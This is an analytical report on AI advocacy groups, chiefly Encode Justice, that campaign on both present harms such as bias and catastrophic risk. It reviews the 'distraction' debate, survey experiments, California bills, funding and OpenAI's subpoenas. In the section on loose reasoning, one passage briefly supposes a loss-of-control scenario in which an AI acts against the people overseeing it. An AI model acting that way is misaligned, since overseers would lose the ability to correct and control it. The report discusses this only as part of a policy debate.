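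The two agendas also conflict over whether to publish models openly. Outside researchers can examine an open model for bias without asking its developer's permission, but anyone can remove its safeguards. A group that works on both agendas has to settle such conflicts internally before it can take a position.

### The distraction argument

Critics of the catastrophic-risk agenda argue that warnings about future catastrophe draw limited attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now. According to Sætra and Danaher, the AI researcher Mark Riedl made a version of this point in 2023 when he noted that research funding and attention are limited. The argument can hold even if the warnings are sincere. If a senator has two aides who understand technology and they spend a month preparing a hearing on extinction, they can't spend that month on tenant screening.

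Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed a more elaborate version from articles in the press. In that version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies get to steer public debate toward future risks.
- Politicians write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

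The version then adds that these effects distract from present harms.

They found little support for any of these claims. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Executives have dominated policy in other industries too, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and withdrew the feature. A company using distant dangers to avoid discussing present ones would not behave this way. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same year he vetoed SB 1047. They also argue that concern about one danger of a technology can spread to others, so attention is not always zero-sum, though they accept that some distraction is possible.

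Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, so it is not a neutral assessment. The paper also addresses a version of the argument that is easier to attack than Riedl's. Someone can believe that lawmakers have limited time without believing that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. The California example shows that politicians could act on present harms while debating catastrophic ones, but it doesn't show how much more they would have done without that debate.

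Sætra and Danaher answer the simpler version with an analogy from risk management. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for long-term changes that threaten its whole business, and competent managers work on both in proportion to the risks. The analogy is helpful only up to a point, because the company has a single board that sets its budget, and nobody divides society's attention between AI's harms in that way.

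### What survey experiments have found

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

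The existential-risk headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effects on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If the headlines distracted people from these harms, the effects should be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
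|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and some would look significant by luck.

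Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a drop in perceived impact in the second experiment, is the largest effect in the table and only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves to be taken seriously. But the third experiment found a small, statistically insignificant rise. It was larger, and its participants rated every statement in each category, whereas those in the second rated only one. So reading about extinction probably doesn't make people care less about present harms, and it certainly doesn't make them care much less.

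The design is limited because participants could rate everything as serious, while the distraction argument is about what people neglect when they have to choose. Participants also read a few headlines once, which is very different from following the news for three years. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

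Daniel Friedrich surveyed students for a four-week course project in 2023 and reported a more encouraging result. Respondents who answered questions about AI safety first reported more support for policy against AI bias than those who answered questions about bias first (effect size β = 0.23). Concern about one problem also correlated positively with concern about the other, with a coefficient of 0.28.

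However, only 82 people took part, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. Friedrich compared three measures of concern in both directions, and only one of the six comparisons gave a significant result. If question order had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of getting at least one significant result would still be roughly one in four. The survey is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's main finding, but it is weak evidence that warnings about catastrophe help the ethics agenda.

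In a newer, related study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. They also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe, large-scale AI risks and compared their answers before and after. Readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost some confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong. The data fitted a change in confidence about 37 times better than no change, and a change in views of AI's social impact more than 147,000 times better.

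Hou and colleagues did not ask whether readers cared less about bias or privacy, so they did not test the distraction claim. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did not test it either, because it surveyed views on existential risk, but not on present harms, among the audience of a Harvard book talk that March. The results from Hou and colleagues still matter for dual-agenda groups. Readers did not blame developers more for harm, although the argument about unaccountable companies depends on their doing so. Less faith in testing might also weaken support for audits, one of the measures that both camps want, although it could equally make people ask for stricter ones.

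To study what makes people want to act, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

This almost reverses the distraction argument. If frightening people about extinction doesn't persuade them, catastrophic-risk groups have a practical reason to talk about present harms. But that reason applies to only some of these harms, because messages about inequality also did poorly, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that stories about AI bias seem abstract to many people. A group that chose its causes by such tests would take up chatbots and children before discrimination, as Encode has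 done. Ethics researchers who fear that the other camp will use their concerns as "rhetorical cover" could reasonably cite this study.

### Money and lawmakers' time

None of these experiments measured what foundations fund or how legislators spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI's risks, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individual people, but says that questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention are still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

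The funding evidence from 2023 mostly goes against the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI ethics organizations continued to receive money after extinction became a prominent topic. For example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Foundations often plan grants long in advance, so a shift in priorities could have taken longer to appear. But Ford has different interests from the effective altruist donors who fund much of the catastrophic-risk work, and there is little reason to think that money spent on one agenda would otherwise have gone to the other.

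The two agendas more plausibly compete for lawmakers' time, but the evidence is mixed. The essay *Big bang, low bar* notes that discussion of existential risk had reached the White House and Downing Street by late 2023. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international processes and national laws were better suited to addressing present harms. In the United States, President Biden's executive order that autumn covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the dangers of advanced models.

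The news media seem to have stayed focused on present harms. In one of the regions that *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined, societal risks made up 50.9% of the coverage of AI risks and existential risks made up 6.7%.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from AI committees in 18 US states and found that the committees consistently emphasized AI's benefits over its risks, and that their discussion of risks was often cursory. In those states, both agendas were probably losing more attention to the promise of economic growth than to each other. A direct test of the distraction argument would compare the hearings and staff time a legislature gave to discrimination before and after it took up a frontier model bill.

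## What working on both costs with each camp

Even if work on one agenda takes little attention from the other, a group that works on both can lose the trust of people who work on only one. AI ethics advocates may decide that the group's warnings about extinction help AI companies, while catastrophic-risk advocates may see its chatbot campaigns as a sign that it no longer thinks carefully about the larger danger. People often predict this loss of trust, but there is little public evidence that it has happened.

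### What counts as a credibility cost

A credibility cost is trust or cooperation that a group loses in one camp because it also works on the other camp's agenda. Outsiders can look for four signs:

| Sign | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Public rebuke | An organization criticizes a named group, or a bill the group sponsors, for its choice of harms | A general attack on talk of extinction |
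| Refused signature | An organization says that it declined to sign, and why | A name missing from a list |
| Lost partner | An ally ends joint work over the group's other agenda | Two groups stop working together because a campaign is over |
| Departure | A staff or board member leaves over the mix of causes | Ordinary turnover |

A group that works on both can lose an ally for reasons unrelated to its work on catastrophic risk. In June 2024, a month after Encode Justice published *AI 2030*, EFF wrote that its network of local groups was "especially proud to ally with Encode Justice chapters", so Encode's turn to catastrophic risk had not ended that alliance by then. Encode later moved away from student volunteers. If its chapters have since left the network, it is most likely because they stopped operating.

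A logo missing from a statement's website also doesn't show that the organization declined to sign. In September 2026, the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* displayed only about 40 logos. It left out the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, but it also left out Encode, which did sign.

### What ethics advocates said about SB 1047

The clearest criticism from the ethics side was about SB 1047, the frontier model bill that Encode Justice cosponsored in 2024. According to KQED, Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said the bill showed that California lawmakers focused too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. Hanna wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations and to set standards for potentially discriminatory technology that contractors adopt.

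Encode Justice could hardly object to the proposed ban, since its students had earlier campaigned for a federal ban on government use of facial recognition. The disagreement was about what lawmakers should do first. Hanna criticized the legislators and their bill without naming Encode Justice, so the criticism harmed the group indirectly at most.

Two other advocates were friendlier. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute praised a California measure, probably SB 1047, for addressing harms before products reach the market. She added that it did not cover many current problems, such as bias in the algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets healthcare. Her tone was warmer than in 2023, when she warned about "fear-mongering". Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for a separate bill against discrimination, called the legislature's passage of SB 1047 important progress.

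All three thought the state still had to deal with discrimination, but only Hanna treated SB 1047 as a sign of the wrong priorities. Three people are too few to represent a field, but their comments show that an ethics advocate can dislike what a frontier model bill omits without opposing the bill or its sponsors.

### Bills that leave out discrimination

The complaint about omissions was stronger because AB 2930, the discrimination bill, failed in the same session. It would have made developers assess the effects of their AI systems and send the results to California's Civil Rights Department. It would also have outlawed discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and healthcare, with a fine of $25,000 for each violation. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, where state agencies were already drafting rules, and its author withdrew it.

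Nothing suggests that SB 1047 caused AB 2930 to fail, though a tenants' advocate could reasonably feel that the other camp had got its bill through the legislature while theirs died. According to KQED, large technology companies lobbied against both bills. AB 2930 also drew opposition from nearly 100 companies across many industries, including the health insurer Blue Shield of California, Bumble and Pfizer. The simplest explanation for why AB 2930 had the harder time is that a rule on discriminatory software affects any business that uses such software, whereas SB 1047 would have affected only a few developers.

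A dual-agenda group might prefer two bills to one. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 30 care mostly about discrimination and another 30 mostly about catastrophic risk. A bill with strong rules on both could get 60 votes. But if insurers and hospitals persuade 12 of those members to vote no because of the discrimination rules, the whole bill fails with 48 votes, including its rules on catastrophic risk. Separate bills avoid this problem, but each starts with only 30 votes and needs support from the other camp.

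Losing credibility would do real damage here, because ethics advocates who help pass a frontier model bill will expect help with their own bill the next year and may stop cooperating if it doesn't come. A dual-agenda group can therefore be judged fairly by whether it lobbies about as hard for the other camp's bill as for its own. Encode has done little on discrimination recently, so it is more exposed to the charge of not returning help than to any other criticism from the ethics side.

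Gerard de Graaf, who directed the European Union's San Francisco office, said that AB 2930, SB 1047 and a bill on labelling AI-generated content would together do most of what the EU's AI Act set out to do. That year, AB 2930 and the labelling bill stalled in the legislature, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Supporters of AB 2930 also made a moral argument. A piece in Tech Policy Press quoted a question about an older person who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" The question is effective against anyone who treats such harms as minor. But it doesn't show which bill should come first, because someone can agree that losing health coverage is a disaster and still think a pandemic would be a larger one.

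### Making speculative fears respectable

Critics also charge that groups with a good record on present harms make talk of extinction respectable. Timnit Gebru still rejects such talk. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports her view that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. Gebru called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two days before the interview, several of these leaders had signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House, which gives some support to her complaint about self-regulation.

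Gebru was criticizing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, not advocacy groups. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation want binding laws, so her criticism applies to them only if those laws would require little more than companies already do.

Revanur partly concedes this about the laws in California and New York. She told 80,000 Hours that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. She thinks the main benefit is that well-resourced states are building the capacity to regulate quickly if the federal government fails to act. But she also said that states often lack expertise, as well as the security practices needed to handle sensitive information from AI laboratories. Her reply will therefore be more convincing if the states hire people who can find the flaws in a safety plan.

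AlgorithmWatch worries that stories about superintelligence already affect where funding goes. It points to $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of catastrophic-risk work, directed to AI safety research. It is impossible to say how much of that money depended on any dual-agenda group's reputation, and it may well be none.

The charge also assumes that the fears are unfounded. If AI could escape human control, making people take that possibility seriously is a public service. Ethics advocates who put the chance near zero have good reason to object to Encode's work, and Encode could not remove that objection by treating its allies better.

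### Speaking for affected communities

Some ethics advocates think that campaigns about AI should start from the people it affects. Amba Kak, who leads the AI Now Institute with Myers West, said that her organization had focused on government policy, but that policy work would fail unless people built power "from below". She wanted AI to matter to people because it affects their material lives, "not as this abstract tech thing over there". Human rights advocates writing in Just Security similarly wanted to reclaim the idea of AI safety for social justice, working with affected communities. Neither statement was about Encode or a similar group.

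The charge would once have fitted Encode Justice quite well, since it claimed in *AI 2030* to speak for millions of young people. Encode now lets partners such as bereaved parents tell their own stories, without, as Revanur said, "putting words in their mouth".

This is an improvement, since a bereaved mother knows more about the harm than a lobbyist and can contradict the lobbyist. But Encode still has a say in whom it invites, and Revanur did not describe giving partners a vote on what Encode works on. Letting people speak for themselves protects Encode much more from the charge that it invents support than from the charge that it picks harms that poll well.

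### The dilution objection

People focused on catastrophic risk mainly worry that a group that relies on a coalition will dilute its demands. A coalition can demand only what all its members will accept, which may be far less than the danger requires. Qureshi raised this "lowest common denominator" problem with Revanur, who called it "a fair concern".

A coalition of both camps would have to be very broad. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes civil society's response to AI as small and split between present harms and extinction, with less than 0.1% of global AI funding going to civic safety initiatives. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* compares it with the climate movement, whose members disagree about a lot but share the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. Striking Hollywood writers, neighbours protesting against a data centre and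 researchers who study superintelligence share no such goal. Rogers suggested in the article that these groups might find one if they met regularly, but many people doubted it.

Revanur's first answer was that people with very different goals find it much easier to unite against something than to support something. That is true of the fight against federal preemption, which she was talking about, but it does not help with a bill that has to set rules.

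SB 53 is a better test. San Francisco Public Press reported that critics saw loopholes in the bill after lawmakers weakened it, and its sponsors gave up third-party audits, among other things. But partners from the ethics agenda do not seem to have been responsible for these changes. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis, a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported SB 53, as did Anthropic. All the opponents it lists are business and industry groups. It also notes that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions after late amendments, so some of the listed supporters may have been unhappy with the final text.

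Dilution by allies would occur if, for example, a child-safety group asked Encode to drop an audit requirement because it was endangering a bill on chatbots. No public example has emerged, although such requests would probably be private.

Some recent demands also count against the objection. Allies from outside the catastrophic-risk camp signed both the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a clause against superintelligence, and the September 2026 letter to the Senate, which calls for mandatory audits.

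It is still unclear how firmly these allies would hold to such demands. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was "the only issue" on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. The newspaper noted that such allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Allies who don't expect a catastrophe have less reason to accept burdensome measures to prevent one.

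In *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim writes that safety advocates found themselves at odds with progressives in primaries in North Carolina and California because those progressives gave existential risk little weight. Hashim thinks public anger about AI may be the only way to get existential risk onto the political agenda. But this requires a lasting coalition that cares about both kinds of risk, and Hashim says its foundations "look shaky".

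Catastrophic-risk advocates disagree about whether to seek broad public support. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht opposed the increasingly popular idea of organizing ordinary people to pressure politicians. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* took nearly the opposite view after a violent attack that safety groups had condemned. It suggested the attack may have been a foreseeable result of technical experts raising the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. A group that works on both issues will lose some credibility with one side of this dispute and probably gain some with the other.

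Working on both issues also leaves less time for each. Time that Encode's lawyer spends on a child-safety bill can't go to frontier models. For a small team this loss is certain, but it may be worthwhile if the work brings in an ally who later helps defeat preemption.

### Critics who want a pause or stronger laws

Groups that want to halt the development of more powerful AI have accepted some compromises. PauseAI endorsed SB 1047, and its chief executive, Joep Meindertsma, told reporters he was happy that California's legislature had passed so many different kinds of AI bills in 2024. He was worried that states and countries want both to regulate AI and to win the race to build it. PauseAI and ControlAI signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside groups that work on chatbots and children. PauseAI does not appear to have publicly attacked SB 53, though this is weak evidence that its members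 were satisfied.

People outside the pause movement have said they would prefer stronger laws. *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (Munoz, 2025) quotes Hamid Ekbia of Syracuse University, who thought SB 53 placed too much burden on whistleblowers. Ekbia said he would have expected "more aggressive measures" in a different political climate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a dual-agenda group, called the law inadequate as a federal standard. So wanting stronger rules does not distinguish single-agenda groups from dual-agenda ones.

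Qureshi also objected that a weak law might set a low bar for other states and for Congress. Revanur replied that Illinois legislators had passed a requirement for third-party audits the day before the interview, and that a state is more willing to act when another has gone first. She also said that the order of political steps matters, and that SB 1047 may have made things worse by proposing too much too soon. She expects Encode to ask for more if the danger grows.

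The other criticism was that Encode had tried to appease OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel. Encode complained publicly, but it also issued a statement saying that OpenAI "wants to be a force for good" and that people criticized it disproportionately. Revanur said Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state where Encode worked and wanted to be able to cooperate with the company later. OpenAI has since backed the Illinois bill. Revanur thinks this partly vindicates her approach, though she also credits pressure from OpenAI's employees.

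Both criticisms are about compromising with legislators and companies. A group that lobbied only on catastrophic risk would face them too, so they don't result from combining the two agendas.

### Loose reasoning

Revanur described to 80,000 Hours how advocacy can damage a person's thinking. She said AI advocates have to practise "two opposite habits of mind", and that getting better at one tends to weaken the other.

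Advocates learn to persuade by simplifying a message and finding out what moves each audience. Taken too far, this habit produces people who master a message without ever asking whether it is true. People in AI safety reward the habit of careful analysis. When someone makes an offhand remark at lunch, a colleague asks why it would be true and examines the reasoning. Revanur thinks this habit explains why the AI safety community was right about many things when others were wrong, but she says analysis alone doesn't change anything in the world.

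The problem is probably worse for a group that works on both issues, because it has to explain its work to more audiences. A sentence that appeals to conservatives, grieving parents and machine learning researchers alike is likely to be vague. But Revanur was describing AI advocacy in general, and did not say that working on both issues made the problem worse.

A reader's comment on Transformer is one example of what a careful critic might object to. Responding to an opinion piece that connected several AI risks, the reader denied that loss of control is an extension of concentrated power or job losses. In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI acts against the people who oversee it, which could happen under any distribution of power. The reader also rejected an estimate that more than 70% of jobs are not exposed to automation, and argued that superintelligence would threaten everyone's job regardless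 of race or sex.

This is one comment, not an organization's position, but the point about loss of control seems correct. The criticism applies to groups that say both harms have the same cause, but not to those that say only that the same regulator could deal with both. Encode Justice mostly took the second, safer position in its 2023 letter on licensing, which asked for one office to handle two kinds of risk.

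Revanur's remedy is to step back periodically and ask whether she is wrong about something important. She said this is how she came to take catastrophic risk seriously after years of dismissing it. She also advises advocates to surround themselves with smart people who will disagree with them without an ulterior motive. These habits are sensible, but outsiders can't observe them and have to judge Encode by its public statements.

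### Fixed limits and free-speech review

Encode also tries to limit these problems by deciding in advance what it will and won't support. Revanur said it keeps "very clear internal bright lines" and tells partners when a proposal has gone too far.

Her example was Nathan Calvin's free-speech review of partners' child-safety bills. If a bill required chatbot companies to check every user's age, adults might have to show identification before asking about an illness or a political subject. A digital rights group that wanted to protect children from chatbots could still oppose such a bill.

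The review could save Encode from losing allies who care about civil liberties, but it could also annoy the partner who brought the bill. Revanur says personal trust prevents most of this damage. Adam Billen runs monthly calls with hundreds of allies in the campaign against preemption, and Encode has now fought preemption three times alongside many of them.

All of this comes from Encode, and much of it is hard to verify. The bright lines are internal, and Revanur did not name a bill that Encode had refused to support. A public list of such refusals, with reasons, would be much better evidence, though it might embarrass the partners who had asked for support. This kind of trust also depends heavily on a few people. If Billen left, Encode might find that some allies had trusted him more than the organization.

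### What changed in autumn 2026

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The attention could have made it easier to talk about catastrophe, since more people were doing it, or it could have provoked the critics.

Critics kept speaking out. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) called extinction a fantasy that "distracts from the real damage AI is already doing". Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* described it as a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. Gebru's interview appeared in the same weeks. The arguments were familiar and still aimed mainly at the companies and their employees.

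At least one left-wing magazine, Current Affairs, took a different line. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argued that AI clearly risks "many kinds of catastrophic harms", whether or not extinction is one of them, and asked why private companies should have such power over the future. People who have always distrusted AI companies can accept this argument without changing their minds about superintelligence. If more of them do, groups like Encode will find it easier to discuss catastrophe with the ethics side. However, one article doesn't establish a trend, and none of these pieces was a statement by an ethics organization about a dual-agenda group.

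There is even less evidence from the catastrophic-risk side. The surge might have made dilution harder to justify, because a group that can win public support by warning about extinction has less need for allies with other concerns. But Americans for Responsible Innovation looked for such allies that September, when it gathered signatures for its letter to the Senate.

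## Funders, party ties and the charge of being a front

Encode's opponents have also suggested that it works for someone else. In 2025 OpenAI asked whether rivals such as Elon Musk were behind it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and companies, spoke of a "vast force" trying to slow AI down. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) tied Encode and its frequent partner, the Secure AI Project, to Democratic donors. Ethics critics have complained more broadly about the donors behind catastrophic-risk work. AlgorithmWatch, for example, pointed to Open Philanthropy's spending. But none of these critics seems to have called Encode a front.

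The charge of being a front conflates three questions: who funds the group, whether the money changed its positions, and whether the accusation has reduced its influence. A group can take money from a controversial donor and still hold the views it held before.

### Who pays Encode and the Secure AI Project

Public copies of nonprofits' tax returns usually leave out donors' names, so outsiders depend on what a group chooses to disclose and on the grant lists funders publish.

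Encode's *Donate* page names seven funders, without amounts: America's Promise Alliance, the Future of Life Institute, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Archewell, Heising-Simons and We Are Family foundations. The list omits at least one funder, Susan Crown Exchange, whose *Tech and Society* page describes Encode Justice as one of the groups in its youth technology programme. Encode says it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, though it has accepted gifts from ordinary employees at all of those companies.

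It also does not name Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. According to the Washington Examiner, Revanur told Politico in 2023 that Omidyar's philanthropies were her group's main source of money. InfluenceWatch, a critical website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, also lists the network among Encode's early funders. But Omidyar Network's list of grants current in early 2024 does not include Encode. One possible reason is that Encode Justice was then a project of Future Incubator, which handled administration for youth groups and could have received grants on Encode's behalf. A grant may also have ended before then, and the network lists past grants separately.

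Some Omidyar money may still reach Encode indirectly. *Omidyar Network Fund Inc*, a page in Kindora's database of grantmakers, lists the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund among the network's programmes. The Youth Power Fund gave its 2026 grantees between $50,000 and $100,000 each. The Examiner reports that recent tax filings show grantmakers linked to Omidyar and to major Democratic donors still supporting Encode, but it gives no amounts.

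Encode's largest recorded grants come from donors who care mainly about catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) page lists a recommended grant of $250,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends another $516,000. The fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. About $29 million of the $34 million it allocated that year went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The two grants total $766,000, a lot for an organization that had three full-time employees in October 2025. Encode's total budget would show how much it depends on them.

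The fund's method makes its figures easy to misread. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and software combined those estimates with Tallinn's view of how far to trust each evaluator. Evaluators on the fund's "Freedom Track" accounted for $504,000 of Encode's money. Those on its "Fairness Track", including Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, recommended nothing for Encode, but probably not because it neglects discrimination. They recommended $19,000 for the Secure AI Project, which concentrates on severe harms from advanced AI, and only $1.8 million in total, against $14 million from the Freedom Track.

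Encode's rule on company money bars funding from executives of frontier companies but not from investors in them, so it doesn't cover Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. He was funding work on catastrophic risk before OpenAI existed, so there is little reason to think he supports Encode in order to help Anthropic. Still, Encode lobbies on laws that bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would be easier to defend if its rule also covered large shareholders.

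The Secure AI Project does not publish its donors, according to the Washington Examiner. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a recommendation of $383,000 for the project and an earlier advance of $520,000. Applicants keep an advance that exceeds the final recommendation, so the project apparently received $520,000 in total from that round. Nick Beckstead, who leads the project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and its policy director also worked there. Their careers suggest that Open Philanthropy or its successor, Coefficient Giving, might also have funded the project, but they don't show that either did.

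Either group could show who funds it by publishing a list of every large donor, with amounts and dates. A patient journalist could reconstruct part of that list without the groups' help, because private foundations must report their grants in their tax returns.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

OpenAI tried to get such a list from Encode through the courts. Around the start of 2025, Encode had filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case, supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode had doubts about how the new board would govern the company and how much the OpenAI Foundation would receive, and that the plan seemed to contradict OpenAI's founding charter.

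Encode was also sponsoring SB 53 that summer. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August, during negotiations over the bill, OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Revanur said that serving a general counsel individually was unusual. She and her colleagues worried that their private conversations with legislators would leak, and took new security measures.

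OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later released the nine requests, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces them in full. Mowshowitz is a harsh critic of OpenAI's lobbying and was an evaluator on the Freedom Track that recommended most of Encode's 2025 grant, but the wording of the requests is OpenAI's.

| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Limited to Musk or other named parties? |
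|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Records of coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute on advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Communications with the same parties about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Records of actual or possible donations from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | The name of every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
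| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Records of Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Documents on a February 2025 bid for OpenAI or any other bid | No |

The questions about the Future of Life Institute had more basis than those about Meta. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and the institute's grant to Encode was already public. The seventh request is much harder to justify. It would have covered Calvin's messages to a legislator about the wording of a transparency bill, even if they were unrelated to Musk.

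Encode declined to hand over documents and said that Musk did not fund it. When the first press reports appeared in September, Revanur called any suggestion that Encode had another motive "false and a distraction". Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the full story. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), he said he hadn't wanted a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to replace discussion of the bill. On 10 October he accused OpenAI on X of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Revanur said the thread got six million views.

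Kwon replied that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He said that subpoenas are routine, that the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand, and that lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said OpenAI had only commented on SB 53, not opposed it. Revanur says OpenAI dropped its formal opposition but kept lobbying against the bill.

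Some of the sharpest criticism came from current and former OpenAI insiders. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of the company's work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said he had received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas.

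Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the requests about Musk, since anyone who files a brief in a lawsuit can expect the other side to ask who is paying. It is less convincing for Johnston, who said that neither he nor the Midas Project had taken part in the case. Kwon answered that they had campaigned against the restructuring, but so had many people with no connection to Musk. The breadth of the requests doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, since lawyers tend to ask for too much at first. OpenAI's internal messages about whom to subpoena, and when, would be the best evidence of its motive.

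In a later statement, Encode called OpenAI's concern about collusion reasonable and the company's success "critical to American dominance", but still criticized its conduct. By May 2026, Revanur said that relations with OpenAI had improved quite a bit. She remembered the support from the company's employees best.

### The charge of left-wing ties

The Washington Examiner's article of 22 April 2026 cites the Omidyar money as part of its evidence about Encode's politics, along with staff who had worked for Democrats or left-leaning groups. Revanur, for instance, had interned for Cori Bush, then a Democratic member of Congress. The article also mentions a blog post, since removed by Encode, that criticized the immigration agency ICE.

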